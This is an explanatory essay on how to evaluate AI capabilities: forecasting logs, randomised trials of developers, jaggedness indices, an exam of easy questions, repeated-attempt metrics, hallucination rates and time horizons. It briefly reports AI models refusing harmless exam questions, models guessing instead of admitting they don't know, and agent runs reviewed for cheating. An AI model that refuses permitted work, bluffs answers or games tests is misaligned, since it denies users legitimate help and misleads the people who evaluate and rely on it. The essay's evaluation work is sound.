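In Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Pre-Obsoleted Report 1* (2026), Dwivedi, Meincke, Lilach Mollick and Ethan Mollick describe spending six months learning in detail how to build video games with AI agents. They let an agent try a task, watched where it failed, guided it to a method that worked and saved the method as written instructions. One agent acting as a "3D artist" struggled to make a textured barrel, but this apparent weakness came partly from how the team had divided the work. A coordinating agent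 made the barrel reliably when it could call on separate instructions for modelling it, flattening its surface into a map and painting the map.

Newer models and software made many of these workarounds obsolete within months. The team's prediction that taste would be the hardest part to automate held up better. Agents completed every feature on a list but still produced games that were frustrating to play. This agrees with what Mollick saw in Fable, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he worked on both.

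### How people generalise from one answer to another

Whatever method they use, testers see a few answers and infer how the model will do on everything else. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this inference through an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles.

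Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy didn't change how people expected it to do at arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, their revisions were regular enough for a small language model to learn. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, the small model could tell them apart 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). People seem to assume that a model that fails an easy question will fail hard ones too, which is a sensible inference about a human candidate but often wrong about a model with uneven abilities.

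The inference also failed on nearly identical questions. Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three people held in a football match after they swapped places. People who saw that answer became more confident that the model would get the next such question right, but it got it wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how such mistakes can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tries both may see that A is only good for arithmetic and conclude that B can do all mathematics. If the user then gives B equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong, while A, which is given only arithmetic, will make no mistakes.

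To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with their simulation of people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when mistakes were so serious that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on the model. They conclude that large models can create false confidence.

But the difference at that strict setting is tiny. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best of the eight, a much smaller model called Alpaca, scored 0.392. With mistakes weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average probability that people would give to a model being wrong on the questions it does get wrong. The simulated people therefore gave every model around a 60% chance of correctly answering questions that it would fail. This result is stronger evidence that people can't predict where a model will fail than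 that better models mislead them more.

The participants had seen only one answer from a model they couldn't name, so the study measures first impressions. Experienced users may do better, and Vafa and colleagues recommended repeating the survey as people learn. The models are now far out of date, but Kelly and colleagues found something similar to the football problem in the best models of 2026, which were inconsistent on closely related easy questions.

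### METR's trial of programmers in 2025

Long experience of a task does not guarantee good judgment about a model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

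| Effect of allowing AI on the time a task took | Change |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers beforehand | 24% less |
| Estimate by the programmers afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just finished the work. The measured slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to other settings or later models. The projects were large and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

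In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also warned that still citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, and the range again included no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR decided to change the design because the trial was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from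 AI.

Most of the later evidence relies on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day, even if the chart doesn't matter much. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

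Records from software companies give another reason for caution. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, describes data that Faros AI collected on 22,000 programmers. Individual output had risen, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per programmer had grown several times faster. A programmer who counts only the time spent writing code will miss the extra review time and bugs.

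METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that the staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates. If so, people can improve their judgment of AI by learning how wrong their past judgments were.

### Keeping score

A log of forecasts provides that feedback. The accountant's first five entries might look like this, where 1 means the first attempt met her standard and 0 means it didn't.

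| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a month's bank statement to the ledger | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Write a formula that spreads the cost of a van over five years | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Find the duplicate among forty photographed receipts | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Write a payment reminder that she would send unedited | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Recommend which supplier to drop | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
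| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.262 |

The last column is the square of the difference between forecast and outcome, and its average is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good forecasts are. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who has no idea and always says 0.5 scores 0.25, which is slightly better than the accountant's 0.262. She expected the model to succeed 70% of the time, but it succeeded 40%.

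The payment reminder accounts for more than 60% of her total error. She had assumed that a model that writes fluently would also write tactfully to a touchy customer, and her log gives her reason to test that assumption. It's too early to conclude that she is a poor forecaster, since her score would have been 0.102 if that one reminder had been good enough. She needs dozens of forecasts before the average means much, and by then she can also check whether the tasks she rated at 0.9 succeed about nine times in ten.

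Small samples can also mislead her about the model. Suppose she gives it twenty more bank statements and it handles them all correctly. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this is (1 − *f*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 14%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, her result rules out only failure rates above about 14%. If a company gave it 300 statements a year, it could still mishandle about 40 of them.

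Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit, here 15%. To rule out a failure rate above 5%, she would need 59 successes in a row, and for 1% she would need 299. The calculation holds only if the twenty statements are typical of those to come. If she ran the same statement twenty times, she would learn only about that statement. Hand-probing can find a weakness quickly, but establishing that a model is dependable takes formal tests with many repeats.

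### Common errors

Old impressions cause many mistakes because models change so quickly. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counts three major changes in what models and coding agents could do in the year to November 2026. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a blog post from July 2026, shows how fast a careful list can become outdated. Commenting on the post, one reader wrote that if being less than superhuman counted as a limitation, people might as well complain that models couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it that November, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. A tester who can't name the model and the month in which it last failed probably has an outdated view.

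Failures that spread on social media are a biased sample, because people rarely post correct answers. If a model gets a question wrong 1% of the time and 10,000 people ask it, about 100 will see a failure they can post. Asking the question in ten new conversations usually shows whether the failure is common. Developers may also fix the answer to a well-known question without fixing the underlying weakness, so the tester should try a new question of the same kind.

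Familiar riddles can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In one, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. A model can give the usual seven crossings from memory. If the tester says the boat has room for everything and the model still gives seven crossings, it has reproduced the familiar solution without accounting for the change.

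Testers can easily mistake a weak setup for a weak model. Someone who had tried GPT-6 Astra only at low effort might have concluded that it couldn't put a pelican's legs on the correct sides of a bicycle. If a failure disappears when the tester raises the effort, supplies the right tools or switches to the developer's strongest model, the setup was the cause. Refusals need a separate column in the log because they don't show that the model lacks the ability. Turner expects real biology work to run into Fable's safety restrictions, and Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, couldn't test an earlier Fable on computer security for the same reason.

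The hardest error for testers to detect is judging work they don't understand. In the 2023 consultant experiment, graders who didn't know the right answer preferred the AI-assisted recommendations even when those recommendations were wrong. A tester may be making this error if they praise the structure, tone and thoroughness of a piece of work in their notes but don't mention its substance. The tester can also ask a specialist to put a serious mistake into a copy of the work and mix it with the others. If the tester gives that copy the same mark as the original, somebody else should judge the work.

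## Measuring peaks, gaps and reliability

Probing a model by hand shows an evaluator where to look. The evaluator then needs many questions, a common scale and repeated attempts to compare one skill with another, or to measure how often the model fails at something it usually gets right.

### Choosing what to compare

A profile starts with a list of abilities, so it misses any peak or gap outside that list. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider lists of cognitive abilities, practical skills and deployed impacts.

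Psychology's leading schemes for classifying cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, have ten to twenty broad categories, few enough for a reader to take in at once. But the schemes describe human minds, so they may omit skills that only machines have. A high score for "memory" is also hard to interpret until somebody has checked that it correlates with good performance on real tasks.

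Practical skills, such as programming or writing, are easier to connect with a job, and many existing tests measure them. But there are a lot of them. O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. An evaluator who tests only thirty of them, for example, has to justify the choice.

Deployed impacts are the tasks people actually use models for. They interest policymakers, but an ability shows up in the data only after people have started to use it, which is too late for anyone looking for dangerous abilities.

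Whichever list evaluators use, they will find many tests for some entries and almost none for others. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divided cognitive ability into 14 domains and used language models to sort 15,934 conference papers about such models among them. About 22% of the papers dealt directly with the meaning of language and 21% with reasoning, while six of the domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. These figures count research papers, not tests, but an evaluator who builds a profile from whatever tests are available is likely to neglect the same domains.

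A category's overall score can also hide variation within it. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) cite a mathematics test on which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. They look for finer divisions inside the model itself, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into thousands of concepts. For each concept, they average the model's scores on the questions that activate it, giving more weight to questions that activate it more strongly.

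The same data show what a set of tests leaves out. Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to ten common tests and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts, and the tests missed 314 concepts entirely, including some about law and the assistant's own instructions. The method finds only concepts that the autoencoder has learned. Evaluators without an autoencoder for a model can use another model's, but the concepts then come from that other model.

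### Scores on a human scale

A mark of 13 on one test and 41% on another can't be compared directly. Morris and colleagues convert each into a z-score, which measures how far the model is from the average person in units of the standard deviation, or typical spread, of people's marks:

z = (model's mark − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip the result. With a limit of 3, for example, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one task at which a computer is thousands of times better than people would outweigh the rest of the profile. Their example uses a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

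| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: mark | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: z-score | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: mark | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: z-score | 2.29 | 0.47 |

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of a model's clipped z-scores, which is the square root of their average squared distance from the model's own average. With two scores, *J* is half the distance between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro gets (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model improved at both tasks but much more at the weaker one, so its profile became smoother.

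Two tasks can only illustrate the arithmetic, as Morris and colleagues say. The example also uses experts (people who take a selective competition) as the baseline for mathematics but not for puzzles. Both models would have much higher peaks in mathematics if they were measured against average adults.

The tests also cap the z-scores a model can get. The competition has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57. A model that made no mistakes on either would have an index of 0.47, even though its performance would not be uneven. Once models approach full marks, the index partly measures how hard people found each test.

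The index also depends on how many tests represent each skill. Suppose an evaluator used nine mathematics tests and one visual test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on all nine mathematics tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, without any change in the model.

More seriously for safety work, clipping can lower the index when a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a model has a z-score of 6 in finding software flaws and −1 in planning. With a limit of 3, the first score counts as 3, and the index is 2. The next version scores 12 in finding flaws and 1 in planning. The first score still counts as 3, so the index drops to 1. This suggests more balanced abilities, although the model has become far better at something dangerous and has lost the weakness that held it back. Without clipping, the index would have risen from 3.5 to 5.5.

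Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in the index may give early warning of safety problems, but in this example a reader reassured by a falling index would miss the problem. They also mention a method based on medians as an alternative to clipping. Its advantage is that extreme scores affect it little, which is a drawback here because the extreme score is the one that matters. An evaluator concerned with danger should therefore publish the unclipped scores for each skill and treat the index as a rough description of shape.

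### Inferring abilities from thousands of questions

A z-score describes performance on a test the model has already taken. To predict performance on a new task, some researchers try to estimate the abilities behind the scores. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of her jumps helps little, because the bar may have been low. If she reliably clears two metres and fails above that, we can predict that she will fail at three.

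To measure how high each "bar" was, Prunty and colleagues took 19,535 questions from 22 existing tests. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, followed written rules to rate how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities because the raters disagreed about them. They merged the other 16 into eight because demanding questions tend to need several abilities at once and the data couldn't separate those abilities.

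A statistical model then estimates a system's level on each ability from its right and wrong answers. The model assumes that the chance of success depends on the margin for each ability, which is the system's level minus the question's demand. Suppose a system has a level of 4 in language and 2 in planning, close to the averages Prunty and colleagues found, and a question demands 2 in language and 3 in planning. The margins are +2 for language and −1 for planning.

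The prediction depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. If it can, the two margins average 0.5, giving a 62% chance of success (leaving out a constant that the method estimates for all systems together). If the weakest ability alone decides the outcome, the margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between these extremes, which gives 41%.

In a test on 20 simulated systems with preset abilities, the method recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between the true and estimated patterns. But the simulation and the estimate relied on the same assumptions about how abilities combine, so the result shows only that the method works if those assumptions are true.

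The method produced similar profiles for six real systems from Google and OpenAI. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning, practical reasoning and keeping track of objects. The best of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning. These models are now old, and the questions would measure the peaks of newer ones poorly, because no question reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities and few reached level 4.

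Even a good profile predicts only part of what a model will do as an agent. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 15 models handle simulated requests from bank customers. They tried to use seven ordinary test scores to predict how well each model would plan, choose actions and recover from errors. To keep the test fair, they fitted each model's prediction only on models from other developers. The predictions beat a simple average on every aspect, but large differences remained between predicted and actual performance.

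Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, for example, had nearly equal scores for reasoning (70.6 and 69.7) and similar scores for using knowledge (91.0 and 88.1). But in the bank tasks, Gemini scored 39.7 for choosing the right action and GPT-5.5 scored 54.1. The reasoning scores would have been little help in choosing between them for customer service, so an inferred profile is best used to decide which jobs to test.

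### One number for everything

The simplest alternative to a profile is a single score. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which lets people compare models over several years. GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, which is the case for giving each model a single score. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's results on intelligence tests and proposed a general factor behind it. If one factor explains most of the differences between models' scores, a single score loses little information about which model is better.

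Part of the pattern may come from differences in release date. Newer models are trained with more computing power and better methods, so they beat older ones on almost every task, and any collection of models from several years will show a strong common factor. A fairer check would compare models released in the same month.

The argument also concerns differences between models, whereas a jagged profile describes how a model differs from people. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues studied had similar strengths and weaknesses. One number could rank such systems quite well even though every one was much better at recalling facts than at planning. A general factor is therefore compatible with very uneven abilities, and an evaluator can't infer from a high overall score that a model has no serious gaps.

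A composite score also depends on which tests it includes and how it weights them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm's Intelligence Index combines nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The index is mainly text-based and in English, and the firm measures image input separately, so a model could get much better at reading images with little effect on its score. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) was using version 4.2 of the index, and it has since moved to version 5.0. A model's score may therefore differ between versions even if the model hasn't changed.

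Marking rules matter as much as weights. In GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests, models answer 100 questions about long professional documents, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for marking the answers. An answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion that applies to it, about 13 on average. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%. This low score may come from many small omissions rather than a deep gap, since a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would score about 34%.

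### How Google researchers built an exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* applies a similarly strict standard to questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues began with embarrassing model errors that people had shared on social media. They used 500 trial questions to identify 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or obeying an instruction to leave something out. They then wrote new questions that couldn't have appeared in the models' training data.

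Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising when a model got it wrong. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The team then wrote variants that needed the same skill. One family of questions uses pictures of coloured lettering. The original question is about the colour of the second letter in each word, and the variants are about the third letters, the vowels and the second consonants. A model had to get the variants wrong at least once, too.

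Four people tried each of the 315 original questions, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. They typically took a minute and a half per question, and they got 80.3% right. The team threw out the questions that fewer than three people had solved, then removed whole families with ambiguous wording or doubtful answers. This left 136 families of four questions. An image is included in 58% of the questions.

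The human accuracy of 90.8% given in the first section is for the original questions that survived filtering, so the filtering explains some of the rise from 80.3%. No one was tested on the variants, so the researchers' belief that these are equally easy for people is based on their own review.

### Counting successes over repeated attempts

Suppose the accountant from the previous section gives a model the same bank statement six times, each time in a new conversation, and it is right five times. Its accuracy on a single attempt, known as pass@1, is 5/6 or 83%. Two other measures describe what would happen if she ran it several times. With *n* attempts, of which *c* were correct:

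pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second estimates the chance that all of them do.

For *k* = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four of her six attempts. Only one attempt was wrong, so every choice of four includes a correct one, and pass@4, the ceiling, is 1. Five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong attempt, so pass^4, the floor, is 5/15, or one third.

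She could instead have raised 5/6 to the fourth power, which gives 48%. That shortcut is too high on average when there are only a few attempts. The counting formula can be far from the true value for one question, but its errors cancel out over many questions.

The right measure depends on whether the answers will be reliably checked. If software can check a proof, one correct attempt in four is enough, so the useful figure is pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. An accountant who plans to send results to clients without checking them needs pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed.

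Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and extended both measures to families of four questions. A family's floor is the product of its four pass^4 values, so it estimates the chance that all sixteen attempts succeed, four on each question. If a model is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth, its single-attempt accuracy for that family is 96% and its floor is one third. The family's ceiling estimates the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts, on any question.

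### What the best models still get wrong

The table gives results for six of the 18 models at high effort settings. The margin of error for the family floor is about 4 points for the best model and 5 to 8 points for the others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
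| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Small differences between models on one attempt grow when every attempt has to succeed. Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on the family floor. About 4 points of Opus's shortfall come from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because the questions are harmless.

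All six models have family ceilings of at least 98.8%, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. The results for single questions complicate this conclusion. Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost the same, so it is nearly always consistent on any one question. It gets about eleven questions wrong on every attempt, and these account for most of the gap between its ceiling and its floor. If its failures had been scattered at random over all attempts, it would have passed sixteen attempts in a row only about 70% of the time.

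Sol eventually solves slightly more questions than Astra but solves them less consistently. Across the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always fails and the other half from questions that it sometimes fails. Evaluators should report the two separately, because running a model several times and taking the most common answer can help only with the questions it sometimes fails.

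Failing one question hardly predicts failing the others in its family. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced 11. A detail that people would hardly notice may confuse the models, or the question may be harder for people too. Only a test with people could settle that.

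### Errors of sight, and the effect of more reasoning

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common was misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers), followed by miscounting objects (23%). In 173 of the 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly caused mistakes.

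Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes by reading one failed answer for each model and question. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of visual errors at 72%. That share also depends on the exam's mix of questions, more than half of which include an image. A test with fewer images would produce a smaller share of visual errors even if the models were no better at interpreting images.

More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. The table shows how Gemini 4 Carbon's family floor changed with the effort setting.

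| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% |
| Space and position | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Extra reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it helps little if the model misread the image to begin with. The models had no tools in this exam. A model that could run code to measure an image might do better, as the jigsaw example suggested.

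Astra's pass@4 is 97.9% at both low and very high effort, but its pass^4 rises from 90.7% to 97.5%. The extra reasoning made its answers more consistent without reducing the number of questions it failed on all four attempts. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about as well at low effort as at very high effort, so an evaluator has to measure the effect of effort for each model.

### Different questions are hard for people and for models

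People did worst on mathematical and procedural questions, with 76% right, and best on vision, with 84%. Models had the opposite order, from 98% on mathematics down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrow skills, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, so skills that people found easier tended to be harder for models. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models almost always got it right.

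This result supports Moravec's paradox less strongly than it appears to, because Narayanan's objection to the paradox applies here too. The team kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which excluded those that are easy for everybody. It also looked for questions that people could solve easily, which excluded those that are hard for everybody. Removing both groups lowers the correlation. The reversal is real for this exam, but it would probably be weaker in a random sample of everyday questions.

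The selection also affects the other results. The exam concentrates on known trouble spots, so a floor of 74% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 fails a quarter of ordinary simple jobs.

Comparisons over time need care for the same reason. The difference between GPT-5.5's family floor of 51.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% exaggerates the progress, because the team chose questions based on the failures of models that included GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 make a fairer comparison, since both came out after the team had finished collecting questions. The floor rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between them.

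### How often models guess

A mistake does less harm if the model admits that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. A model may decline to answer. The measure that the firm calls the hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

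hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model that always answers and never hedges has a rate of 100%, no matter how much it knows. The rate leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct.

Late in 2026, the differences between models were very large. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October version that dropped questions that had become too easy, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra guessed less without answering fewer questions correctly, so the improvement didn't come from refusing questions indiscriminately.

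A low rate isn't proof of a good model, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The third-lowest rate in the October version, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the opposite profile. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must be wrong on about 12% of all questions. Those wrong answers make up around 57% of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, and that share is its hallucination rate. The table compares it with an invented model that knows much less and is more cautious.

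| Out of 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Cautious model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 24 |
| Partial or not attempted | 90 | 576 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Share of right-or-wrong answers that are wrong | 13% | 6% |

The hallucination rates differ by a factor of 14, but a user would encounter errors only about twice as often with Fable, and would get almost twice as many correct answers. Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. Fable's extra knowledge is worth the added errors for someone choosing a restaurant, but someone checking the dose of a medicine may prefer the model that declines to answer.

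Most ordinary tests give zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so a model can only gain by guessing, and a developer who wants high scores has little reason to train it not to guess. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on these factual questions and 5% to a low hallucination rate, which reduces how much a model can gain from careless guessing.

An evaluator can run a small version of this test by adding questions that have no answer. The accountant might ask for the date of a payment that isn't in the records, and count the reply as correct only if the model reports that the payment is missing. It is also worth giving people the same questions. Kelly and colleagues included a question about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it answered with the name of a real treaty.

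## Testing long and open-ended work

Most exam questions take a few minutes and have known answers, but finding a fault in a large program can take days, and a research plan has no answer key. Evaluators need a common measure of difficulty to test models on long tasks, and people who can judge the results to test them on open-ended work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method as it was before a November 2026 update.

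The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and software can check the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people took two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours. The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because the slowest time affects it more. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking that the task worked.

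METR staff then prepare the agent by choosing a scaffold and fixing accidental failures. They use a small set of practice tasks for this, so that they don't tune the agent on the tasks used to score it. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and review suspicious runs for cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is:

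p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^k

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes an expert, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is 1, so *p* is 50%. The table shows an invented model with a horizon of four hours and a *k* of 1.

| Time the task takes an expert | Odds of success | Chance of success |
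|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

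### What the number means

A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work on its own, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Joining short tasks together doesn't make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. In a long task, such as debugging a complex system, each step depends on what the previous ones revealed.

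A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again could help only with the tasks that had mixed results, which would bring the share solved to about two thirds at most. A user with a recurring two-hour job should therefore test the model on that job directly.

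METR compared models with experts who had never seen the project before, much like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In 2025 METR applied the method to other domains and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model reads the screen and clicks, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, so a model that could handle a two-hour programming task would have managed only one to three minutes of work on a screen.

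Models have since become better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These are the models' own working times, so they can't be converted into a time horizon. The 2025 ratio is no longer a reliable guide to the gap.

Even within software, the same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to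 five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A modest improvement could take a model's horizon from two minutes to 30, which would look like a leap on METR's chart.

### METR's update of November 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). A month later, METR (2026) described even the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still hard enough to measure the most capable models.

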